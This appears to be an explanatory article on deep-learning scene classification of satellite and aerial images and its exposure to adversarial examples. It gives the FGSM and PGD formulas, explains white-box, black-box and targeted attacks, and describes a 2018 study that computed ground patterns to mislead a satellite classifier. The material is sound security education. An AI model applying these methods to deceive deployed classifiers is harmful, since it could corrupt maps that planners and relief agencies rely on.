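# Deep Learning for Classifying Satellite and Aerial Scenes, and Its Exposure to Adversarial Inputs

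## Scene classification and adversarial examples explained

Scene classification assigns one label, such as airport, farmland, harbour or dense housing, to a whole image of the ground taken from a satellite, an aircraft or a drone. City planners use the results to follow changes in land use, and relief agencies use them to map damage after a disaster. Deep neural networks now do most of this work, but a person can make a network mislabel an image by deliberately altering it, often with a change too faint to see. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

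*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example using AlexNet, an early convolutional network. This kind of neural network slides small learned filters over an image and builds larger patterns from smaller ones. AlexNet labels a sharp overhead image of an airplane "Airplane", but after the pixel values are slightly changed, it labels the image "Runway" with high confidence. A person would give both versions the same label.

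### The task and the images

Scene classification gives a whole image a single label. A port is labelled "harbour" whether it holds four ships or forty, and the label doesn't show where they are. Object detection finds particular things in an image, such as ships or vehicles, and draws a box around each one. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel and so traces the outline of each field or roof. Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, note that detection and segmentation usually need far more annotated training data and more computing power, so the single label suits monitoring on a broad scale.

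The literature uses these terms more loosely. "Image classification" can mean labelling whole scenes or labelling pixels. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) define it as assigning labels to "image pixels or regions", but the classifiers they attack label whole scenes.

Assigning one label to a crowded satellite or aerial image is hard even without an attacker. Its objects are scattered over a cluttered background, whereas objects in ordinary photographs tend to fill the frame. Images in the same class can look very different; "farmland", for example, covers many crops in many regions. Separate classes, such as dense housing and suburb, can also look nearly the same.

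The detail an image shows depends on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Zhuang and colleagues use aerial images from the UC Merced collection, a small early test set. These images have a ground sample distance of about one foot and measure 256 × 256 pixels, so each covers a square about 78 m wide. An airliner 40 m long would be about 130 pixels long at this scale, but only four pixels long at 10 m per pixel.

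Scene images also differ by sensor. Optical cameras record reflected sunlight in red, green and blue, and multispectral instruments, such as those on the Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites, add other bands, including near-infrared. Hyperspectral sensors record hundreds of narrow colour bands per pixel, which analysts can use to tell materials apart. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. LiDAR times laser pulses to measure height. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) groups radar, infrared, LiDAR and hyperspectral data with ordinary pictures in its taxonomy of attacks. It notes that images are convenient for attackers because their values vary continuously, so the gradient methods described below apply to them directly.

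### From pixels to a label, and back again

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels with three bands has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 of them. The network passes these through its layers and produces one score for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability.

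In a hypothetical example with three classes, a classifier gives an image scores of 5 for airplane, 2 for runway and 0 for harbour, which correspond to probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1%. If the runway score rises to 6 and the other two stay the same, the probabilities become about 73% for runway and 27% for airplane. The label changes because the runway score is now higher than the airplane score, even though the network's measure of the evidence for an airplane is still 5.

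The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is during training. For classification, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. In the invented case, the loss is 0.05 before the change and 1.3 after it. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each weight. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

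The attacker uses the same method as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which contains one number for each of the 196,608 pixel values. A positive number means that brightening the value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative number means that darkening it would. The attacker therefore knows which way to push every value to raise the loss, after roughly as much computation as one training step on one picture.

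### The attack as an optimisation problem

Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could simply replace the airplane with a picture of a runway. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and a way of measuring size. The attack problem then reads:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The formula describes a search for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that maximises the loss L, where x is the image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formula central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by showing that most earlier attacks were different attempts to solve it.

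The most common measure of a perturbation's size is the maximum norm, ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows every value to change at once, but none by more than ε. Other measures limit the perturbation's length (ℓ2) or the number of values that change (ℓ0). Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, common in experiments on photographs, allows each value to shift by about 3% of the full range.

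A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale and the kind of image. In the best-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used 0.007, which was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network had rescaled its input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read handwritten digits under noise of 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most small colour photographs unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

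The budget rests on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the image really shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that the resulting problem is highly limited and matches real threats imperfectly. They defend it because it is exact enough to test, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Their argument is about models, so it does not establish that a particular perturbation, computed for an image file, would survive being printed or photographed.

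### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack still in wide use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only the gradient's direction, +1 or −1, for each value. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Values with large and small gradients move equally far because the maximum norm limits each value's change separately.

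This crude method worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, a convolutional network mislabelled 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of nearly 97%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original image for the whole length of the move. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may be a poor one halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures again after each:

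xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient there. Each value then moves by a small step α. The projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and in practice also any that has left the valid range of brightness. Then the cycle repeats from the new image. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss, which comes to the same thing as climbing on the loss.)

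This kind of search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To test how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on small images, and a 256 × 256 overhead image has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Still, PGD became the standard attack for testing robustness, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for any test under the maximum norm.

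The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was meant to illustrate a theory, and a network can learn to defeat it by making the gradient at the original image misleading, without becoming any safer against an attacker who takes more steps. Resistance to FGSM alone may therefore be weak evidence of robustness, which matters for the later results in this history. Attacks that use projected gradient descent (PGD) can be checked by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate still rises, the first run stopped too early.

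Other attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than maximising the loss within a fixed perturbation budget. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) write that loss-maximising attacks produce errors more reliably but are easier to see.

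### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple classifier to explain how changes too small to see can add up. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the products, so an image x and weights w give a score of w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under a maximum-norm budget of ε, this change is largest when η = ε · sign(w), which raises each value where its weight is positive and lowers it where its weight is negative. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε · m · n.

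Put in the numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image. There are 196,608 values. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 1/255, the smallest change that the file can store. The worst-case shift is

196,608 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 7.7

Now give each value the same tiny change but choose the direction by tossing a coin. Most of the pushes cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of n, about 443, instead of with n itself:

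443 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.02

The two perturbed images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, and they look equally clean. Suppose the score decides between two classes, and the classifier initially gives the correct one a probability of 99%. The coin-toss noise leaves that probability at 99%, while the aligned perturbation lowers it to about 4%.

This is also why years of testing against ordinary sensor noise gave no warning. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights, and an attacker lines it up on purpose. Image size works in the attacker's favour as well. Doubling the width and height of the image, with weights of the same size, quadruples the worst-case shift and only doubles the random one. (Weights do not usually stay the same size when images grow, so the example shows a tendency and no more.)

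For a linear classifier, the one-step attack FGSM is exactly the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and at a budget of 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%. A budget that large would be obvious in a photograph, but these digit images have only 784 values each.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the same account explains deep networks, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, and the networks inherit the weakness. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its central assumption. Many networks are made of linear pieces that meet at boundaries, and if the explanation held as stated, an image and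 its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. Instead, the line between them crossed significantly more boundaries than a line in a random direction.

That result counts against the claim that networks behave linearly across the whole budget. It doesn't contradict the arithmetic by which many small aligned pushes add up, and it is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' earlier observation that the perturbations PGD finds are less and less related to the original gradient as the budget grows. The linear example is best taken as an explanation of why having a great many inputs makes a network vulnerable in principle. It describes real networks poorly, which is one more reason to recompute the gradient at every step.

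### What the attacker knows and wants

The explanation so far has assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. Some black-box attackers can send the model many images and estimate the gradient from its answers, which may be labels with probabilities or labels alone. Others build their attack on a surrogate model that they control and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, which fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

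White-box attacks require a classifier's weights, which few outsiders would have for a working satellite-image system. The case for studying these attacks anyway comes from cryptography, where designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the mechanism, because such secrets leak. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker will also hold against a less informed one, but the reverse is not guaranteed. A white-box success rate is best understood as an estimate of the worst case, and it can greatly overstate what an outsider could currently do.

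Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, which is enough for an attacker who only wants an airfield to go unnoticed. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a label the attacker has chosen, such as "farmland". The attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising it for the true one, so the plus sign in the FGSM and PGD formulas becomes a minus. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier with 45 classes can succeed with any of 44.

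All the formulas above describe digital attacks, which change the image file after capture. A physical attack changes the scene or the imaging conditions before capture, so its effect must persist in the captured image.

### Counting successes

Three figures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its aim, and here papers count differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, uses a careful version for untargeted attacks:

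success rate = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) / (images right before the attack)

The formula excludes images that the classifier already got wrong, since the attack didn't cause those errors. Carlini and colleagues observe that not every paper does this, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a weak classifier labels 600 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack reduces that to 480 without correcting any of the other labels. The formula gives a success rate of 120 out of 600, or 20%. A paper that counts every wrong label on an attacked image would report 520 out of 1,000, or 52%. For a classifier that starts at 95% accuracy, the two methods give nearly the same rate. *SAIPAS* also calculates the rate for each class and then averages the results, so every class counts equally regardless of how many images it has.

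Even when papers count successes the same way, their success rates are comparable only if they use the same perturbation budget ε, model and image set. A larger budget can only help the attacker, and with no limit any sound attack should reach 100%, so a success rate means little without its ε. Some networks are also easier to fool than others. Image sets differ in their number of classes, image size and share of scenes that were borderline before the attack.

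Attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers' knowledge and aims also match. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand attack kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attacker and more than 64% against black-box attackers who worked from other models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a high success rate measures a different risk for a targeted attack than for one that only degrades performance. If one paper reports a 90% success rate and another 70%, the first attack may be stronger, or it may have had a larger budget.

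## How deep networks replaced hand-made features, from 2010

Until about 2015, most programs for labelling overhead scenes did not use deep networks. Engineers chose which properties of an image to measure, and a simple classifier learned to separate the classes by those measurements. Different groups tested their methods on different images until 2010, when Yi Yang and Shawn Newsam released UC Merced, which became the field's common test. It contains 2,100 aerial images, divided equally among 21 land-use classes. *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (Cheng, Han and Lu, 2017) describes it as the first public high-resolution collection for the task.

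### Measuring an image by hand

Computers first classified satellite images one pixel at a time. This worked in the early 1970s, when a pixel from a Landsat satellite was usually at least as wide as the things analysts were looking for. As sensors improved, each pixel covered less ground, and a grey one might belong to a roof, a runway or a car park. In the 2000s analysts began grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture into regions and classifying those instead. But a freeway and a runway are both long grey strips, and an analyst has to look at the whole scene to tell them apart.

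The simplest description of a whole image is a colour histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each range of red, green and blue. Rotating the image doesn't change the histogram, but two scenes with the same colours in different places get the same one. Texture statistics record how brightness varies over short distances. One of them, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, assigns 1 to a darker neighbour and 0 otherwise, and counts how often each of the 256 possible patterns occurs.

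The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) describes the edges in a small patch of an image. It divides the patch into 4 × 4 cells and, in each cell, measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. SIFT originally searched the image for distinctive points and described only the patches around them. Later versions describe patches on a regular grid.

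These measurements did poorly when used directly. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *AID*, trained a linear classifier on 80% of UC Merced and tested it on the rest. It labelled 46.2% of the test images correctly from colour histograms, 36.3% from local binary patterns, and 32.1% from SIFT numbers averaged over the image, compared with about 5% for guessing.

### The bag of visual words

Averaging discards most of what SIFT measures, because the average of a roof patch and a lawn patch resembles neither. The bag of visual words represents such patches separately. The idea comes from document analysis, where a program can often identify a text's topic by counting its words and ignoring their order.

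The program first cuts the image into patches and describes each one. Xia and colleagues used 16 × 16 pixel patches spaced 8 pixels apart, so a 256 × 256 image gives 31 × 31 = 961 overlapping patches, each with a SIFT descriptor of 128 numbers.

Next, the method builds a vocabulary from the patches of the training images, usually by k-means clustering. K-means starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns every patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Each final centre is a "visual word", which might represent the corner of a roof or a stretch of ploughed soil. Xia and colleagues used 4,096 words.

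The program then replaces every patch in an image with its nearest word and counts:

hₖ = number of patches whose nearest word is k

An image is now a list of 4,096 counts that add up to 961, so at least three quarters of them are zero. Finally, a linear classifier gives each class c a score:

z_c = Σₖ w_c,ₖ · hₖ + b_c

The weights w and offsets b come from labelled training images, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If one word usually matches boat hulls, its weight for "harbour" will be large.

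Xia and colleagues reached 75.5% with this method on the split where averaged SIFT had reached 32.1%. *Land Use Classification in Remote Sensing Images by Convolutional Neural Networks* (Castelluccio, Poggi and colleagues, 2015) lists 76.8% for the original 2010 version. Others then improved the pipeline, mainly by recording where visual words occur in the image, combining colour with edges, and storing more than a count for each word. By 2014 the best hand-made method had reached 94.3%.

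Only the last step of the bag of visual words, training the classifier, uses the labels. The SIFT formula is fixed in advance, and k-means groups patches that look alike whether or not the grouping helps to tell a park from a golf course. The classifier's errors therefore don't change the earlier steps, whereas end-to-end training of a deep network uses errors to adjust every layer.

### Networks trained on everyday photographs

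Convolutional networks had dominated the classification of everyday photographs since 2012, but they needed far more labelled images than were available in remote sensing. Training one on UC Merced meant fitting millions of weights to fewer than 2,000 images, and a network can memorise that many without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

Transfer learning gets around the shortage by starting with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs of animals, household objects and other everyday things. The network's early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, which also occur in aerial photographs. Researchers can leave the network unchanged, run each overhead image through it, and train a small classifier on the outputs of a late layer. Or they can fine-tune the network, which means replacing its final layer with one for the new classes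 and continuing to train it on overhead images.

In 2015, Penatti, Nogueira and dos Santos classified overhead scenes with features reused from CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Castelluccio and colleagues report that this approach reached 93.4% on UC Merced, slightly below the best hand-made method. The result attracted attention because CaffeNet had learned its features without any overhead images, while the hand-made methods had taken years of work on this kind of task.

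Castelluccio and colleagues then compared the options on UC Merced. They divided the dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and averaged the results over the five possible choices. GoogLeNet, a deeper network than CaffeNet, reached 92.9% accuracy when trained from scratch, 94.4% with reused features and 97.1% with fine-tuning. The error rate with fine-tuning was 2.9%, about half the 5.7% of the best hand-made method. Fine-tuning also needed only a fifth as many training steps as starting from scratch, and the whole experiment ran on a notebook computer.

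Their second test set contained satellite tiles of Brazilian farmland in green, red and near-infrared, and the task was to tell coffee from other land. Reused GoogLeNet features scored 84.0%, worse than a simple colour descriptor at 87.0%. Fine-tuning reached 90.8%, and training from scratch did best with 91.8%. The near-infrared band made these images less like photographs, but there were also 1,438 tiles per class instead of 100, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered more.

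Later work with a larger dataset supports the same conclusion. *BigEarthNet* (2019) introduced about 590,000 Sentinel-2 image patches, and a shallow network trained on them was much more accurate than an advanced network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on everyday photographs worked well where the overhead images looked like photographs and labels were few. Castelluccio and colleagues did not expect it to carry over to radar, whose pixel values follow quite different statistics.

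### Larger benchmarks

UC Merced soon became too easy. Cheng and colleagues put the accuracy of deep features on it at almost 100%, and its usual test portion has 420 images, so each image changes the score by about a quarter of a percentage point. Two larger datasets, both published in 2017 and made from Google Earth images, replaced it as the main tests.

AID, from Wuhan University, has 10,000 images of 600 × 600 pixels in 30 classes. Its ground sample distance ranges from about 0.5 m to 8 m. NWPU-RESISC45, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, has 31,500 images of 256 × 256 pixels in 45 classes, taken from more than 100 countries and regions. A third set, EuroSAT (2019), consists of 27,000 small multispectral images from the Sentinel-2 satellites in ten land-cover classes, at 10 m per pixel. (The first attack on a satellite-image classifier used yet another collection, Functional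 Map of the World.)

Xia and colleagues tested old and new methods on the same random splits and averaged the results of ten runs. They used the three networks only to extract features, without fine-tuning them.

| Method | UC Merced, 80% for training | AID, 20% for training | AID, 50% for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT, averaged | 32.1% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Colour histogram | 46.2% | 34.3% | 37.3% |
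| Bag of visual words (SIFT) | 75.5% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| Fisher encoding (SIFT) | 83.0% | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| CaffeNet | 95.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| VGG-16 | 95.2% | 86.6% | 89.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.3% | 83.4% | 86.4% |

Fisher encoding is a refinement of the bag of visual words that also records how the patches assigned to each word differ from that word's average. It was the strongest hand-made method in the comparison, but its accuracy on AID was more than ten points below CaffeNet's. CaffeNet features were more accurate with 20% of the images used for training than Fisher encoding was with 50%. Labeled images were scarce in this field, so needing fewer of them may have mattered more than the gain in accuracy.

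GoogLeNet performed worst of the three networks here, although it had performed best after fine-tuning in the earlier study. Xia and colleagues suggest that the later layers of a deeper network are more specialised for everyday photographs, which reduces performance when they are not retrained.

Researchers usually train on 10% or 20% of the images in NWPU-RESISC45. At the lower setting, a classifier learns from 70 images of each class and is tested on the other 630. *Multi-Granularity Canonical Appearance Pooling for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2020) lists accuracies of 15.9% and 17.9% at the two settings for GIST, a hand-made summary of a scene's spatial layout. A bag of visual words with added position information gets 27.8% and 33.0%, and the paper's own deep network gets 89.4% and 91.7%. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the bag of visual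 words with position information is not the best of the older methods. On AID, Xia and colleagues found that it scored 23 points below the plain bag of visual words.

Several groups at first kept the old pipeline but replaced its SIFT features with the outputs of a convolutional layer. According to *Recent advances and opportunities in scene classification of aerial images* (2018), these hybrids had the best results on the scene datasets of the time.

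### Why learned features suit overhead scenes

Overhead images, unlike everyday photographs, have no natural top or bottom, so an airliner keeps the same label whichever way it points. Engineers can therefore add rotated and mirrored copies of the training images without labelling them again, and a network trained on these copies learns to ignore direction. Colour histograms and SIFT were already largely insensitive to rotation, so this can't be the main reason networks replaced them.

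Scale probably matters more. An AID image can span from 300 m to 4.8 km, so a patch 16 pixels wide can cover 8 m of ground in one image, about the width of a house, and 128 m in another, about the width of a city block. A vocabulary built from patches of one size must represent both. The final layers of a convolutional network can use both small and large patterns. GoogLeNet also applies filters of several sizes in parallel within a layer.

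Scene classes are hard to define by rule. Xia and colleagues deliberately collected buildings in different national styles, shadows falling in different directions, and mountains in summer green and winter white. They also included pairs of classes that look nearly alike. A stadium differs from a playground mainly in having stands, and bare land differs from desert mainly in showing traces of human activity. A formula that detects stands at every scale and in every light would be hard to write, but a network can learn the difference from examples.

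That explanation fits fine-tuned networks best. The networks in the table above had not been trained on overhead labels, so their lead must come from the rich features they had learned from photographs. However, while CaffeNet features identified the three densities of housing in AID about 90% of the time, they identified only 49% of schools and 60% of resorts. Networks often misclassified resorts as parks, a mistake people might well make too.

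### Transformers and foundation models

Around 2020 a second kind of network, the vision transformer, began to compete with the convolutional one. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, with a code for its position. A step called self-attention then updates every patch with information from all the others:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

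The network uses learned weights to compute three vectors for each patch: a query q, a key k and a value v. The queries and keys have length d. The weight aᵢⱼ is large when patch i's query matches patch j's key. A patch of water can therefore use information from a quay at the far edge of the image in a single layer, where a convolutional network would need many. Comparing every pair of patches takes computing time. A 256 × 256 image has 256 patches and 65,536 pairs, and doubling its width and height multiplies the pairs by 16.

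Huang and Hu report that transformers have overtaken convolutional networks on UC Merced, AID and NWPU-RESISC45. According to *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022), AID has no official division into training and test images, so research groups make their own. Small differences between papers' results therefore call for caution.

Labelled overhead images are scarce but unlabelled ones are plentiful, so developers of foundation models for remote sensing pretrain a large network on millions of unlabelled images and then adapt it to many tasks with few labels. RingMo, for instance, learned by masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image. SkySense, which has more than a billion weights, learned from optical and radar images by a contrastive method, which trains the network to give similar vectors to different views of the same place and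 dissimilar vectors to different places.

Vision-language models apply the contrastive idea to images and captions. One network turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a text. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, training raises the probability of the true caption i among all captions in a batch:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

The number τ controls how strongly the formula weights the best match. Once the model is trained, a user can classify images without labelled examples by writing a short description of each class, such as "a satellite photo of a harbour", and choosing the one the model scores as most similar to the image. RS5M, a collection of 5 million captioned overhead images, provides training data for such models. Researchers have since attacked foundation models as well.

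The older benchmarks leave little room to measure this progress. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MEET*, built a much larger test, with 1.03 million images in 80 classes, all at 1 m per pixel. Each image shows a square 256 m wide and comes with two wider views of the same place, the larger 1.28 km across. They fine-tuned each network below once on the central square and once on the widest view. They reported overall accuracy, which counts every image equally, and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the individual classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

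| Network | Pretraining | Central square: overall / balanced | Widest view: overall / balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | Everyday photographs | 81.6% / 56.0% | 82.8% / 52.9% |
| Swin-Large (transformer) | Everyday photographs | 92.2% / 75.8% | 95.6% / 81.5% |
| DOFA (transformer) | Overhead images | 94.9% / 79.3% | 93.3% / 80.4% |
| SkySense (transformer) | Overhead images | 94.5% / 79.8% | 94.9% / 78.5% |

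Pretraining on overhead images helped on the central square, where the two foundation models beat Swin-Large, a transformer pretrained on everyday photographs, by more than two points. With the widest view, Swin-Large did better. Context seems to matter as much as pretraining here, which makes sense because a square full of water may belong to a river or a lake. Li and colleagues' network combines all three views, and with SkySense as its base it reached 97.7% accuracy overall and 89.4% when every class counted equally.

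### High scores and unfamiliar places

Critics object that scores like these come from curated datasets and are a poor guide to performance on new regions or sensors. In *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* (2021), Tuia, Roscher and colleagues complain of a "worrying tendency" to apply new AI methods to remote-sensing problems that are already well solved.

How researchers build their test sets supports the objection. They usually split the images at random, so the same cities, seasons and cameras appear in both training and testing. For AID and NWPU-RESISC45, they also chose the zoom so that an airport or a stadium would fill the frame. A working system instead receives images at a fixed resolution, cut along a grid without regard to where objects are.

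Li and colleagues compared networks trained on different datasets by having them classify 4,323 city blocks in Wuhan, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Lanzhou and Yulin into eight functions, such as housing, industry or education. A network trained on AID was right for 54.6% of the blocks, one trained on NWPU-RESISC45 for 30.2%, and their own, trained on MEET, for 83.8%.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the training data. The three networks had different designs, and some of the failures were unavoidable. AID has no class for hospitals, and NWPU-RESISC45 has none for hospitals or schools, so the networks trained on them could hardly have recognised such blocks. But missing classes don't explain all the failures, because NWPU-RESISC45 has three residential classes and the network trained on it still recognised only 11% of the residential blocks, which made up almost half of the test. A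 classifier that does well on its own benchmark can do badly elsewhere, though this experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the change of place rather than the zoom or the design.

MEET removes the zoom problem but not the regional one, because Li and colleagues split it at random too. It is also smaller than a million images may suggest. Its central squares cover at most about 68,000 km², less than one two-thousandth of the Earth's land. (The paper gives the coverage as 3.3 billion km², which must be a mistake, since the whole surface of the Earth measures about 510 million.)

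An ordinary classifier also can't flag a scene as unfamiliar. It must assign every image to one of the classes it was trained on, so if the training set had no solar farms, it will label a solar farm as something else, such as a car park or a greenhouse. Huang and Hu describe methods that let a network reject unfamiliar scenes, but the standard benchmarks don't test for this because every test image belongs to a known class.

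### More images than people can label

None of this has slowed adoption much, because the alternative is for people to look at the images. Xu and colleagues describe explosive growth in satellite data and link it to the demand for fast, automated analysis. The Earth's land area is about 149 million km², or roughly 2.3 billion squares of the size used in MEET. A person who spent five seconds on each square and worked 2,000 hours a year would take nearly 1,600 years to label them all once.

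Li and colleagues' network takes 0.017 seconds per square on a single graphics card. At that speed, one card would label all 2.3 billion squares in about 15 months, and a hundred cards would do it in under five days, not counting the time to load the images. People could check only a tiny fraction of the labels, so anyone who used the map would have to trust the network for the rest.

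## The 2018 attack on a satellite-image classifier, and what sets overhead images apart

Because people check so few of a classifier's labels, a deliberately caused error could easily go unnoticed. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, tested whether someone could cause such errors by covering part of the ground with a coloured pattern. As far as they knew, nobody had studied adversarial examples for visible-light satellite images before. They computed the pattern and pasted it into stored images, without ever building it. In their most successful experiment, the classifier gave the label they wanted in 53% of cases.

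Researchers at the time disagreed about whether adversarial examples mattered in the physical world. In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that these were not a real concern for self-driving cars, because a perturbation computed for one viewpoint often stopped working from another. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues responded by computing perturbations for many viewpoints at once. Czaja and colleagues adapted that method to satellites.

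### The Functional Map of the World

The images came from a dataset funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes 1,047,691 images from 207 countries and territories. The 63 classes mostly describe what a place is for, such as hospital, border checkpoint, military facility or nuclear power plant. One class, "false detection", covers places that fit none of the other 62. Each image comes with a box around the place to be classified, and the classifier gives one label to the contents of the box.

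Unlike AID and NWPU-RESISC45, the Functional Map of the World has several images of most of its places, with an average of 3.8 years between the first image and the last. Each image comes with its date and time, ground sample distance, cloud cover, camera angle and the position of the sun. Christie and colleagues found candidate places on volunteer-made maps and discarded about 30% of the images as too cloudy. A crowd of 642 people then spent about 2,800 hours drawing bounding boxes.

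Christie and colleagues also trained several classifiers. Czaja and colleagues attacked the one called CNN-I, a DenseNet, which is a convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. Christie and colleagues had pretrained it on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the satellite images. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of images given a label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of a class's images that the network finds):

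F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CNN-I averaged 0.68 out of a possible 1, with 0.89 for crop fields, 0.39 for hospitals and 0.20 for office buildings. It was among the best classifiers available for its dataset, but these scores are far below the near-perfect ones on UC Merced.

### Five differences from ground photographs

Czaja and colleagues listed five ways attacks on overhead images differ from attacks on ordinary photographs: viewing geometry, the atmosphere, change between passes, physical scale and materials.

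A satellite's viewpoint is easier to predict than that of a person with a phone, who can photograph a road sign from any side and at any distance. The satellite follows a known orbit, and its distance from the ground varies little between near-vertical images. The image's metadata include the camera angle and the width of ground per pixel. This helps an attacker, who can calculate fairly accurately how a flat pattern on the ground will look when the satellite is nearly overhead.

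Satellites also photograph the ground at a slant, which makes attacks harder. Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, studied 27 views of Atlanta that one satellite took within five minutes, at angles from 7.8° to 54° from vertical. Their best network for outlining buildings had an F1 of 0.62 at angles up to 25°, 0.43 between 25° and 40°, and 0.22 beyond that. The scores were similar (0.59, 0.41 and 0.22) when they gave all the training images the same coarse resolution, so the coarser pixels of slanted views explain little of the drop.

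Much of the difficulty comes from the height of buildings. In a slanted view, the top of a building shifts sideways relative to the ground by roughly the building's height times the tangent of the viewing angle from vertical. For a building 20 m tall, the shift is about 3 m at 7.8° and 12 m at 30°. If a pattern lay partly on a roof and partly on the street, its parts would no longer line up.

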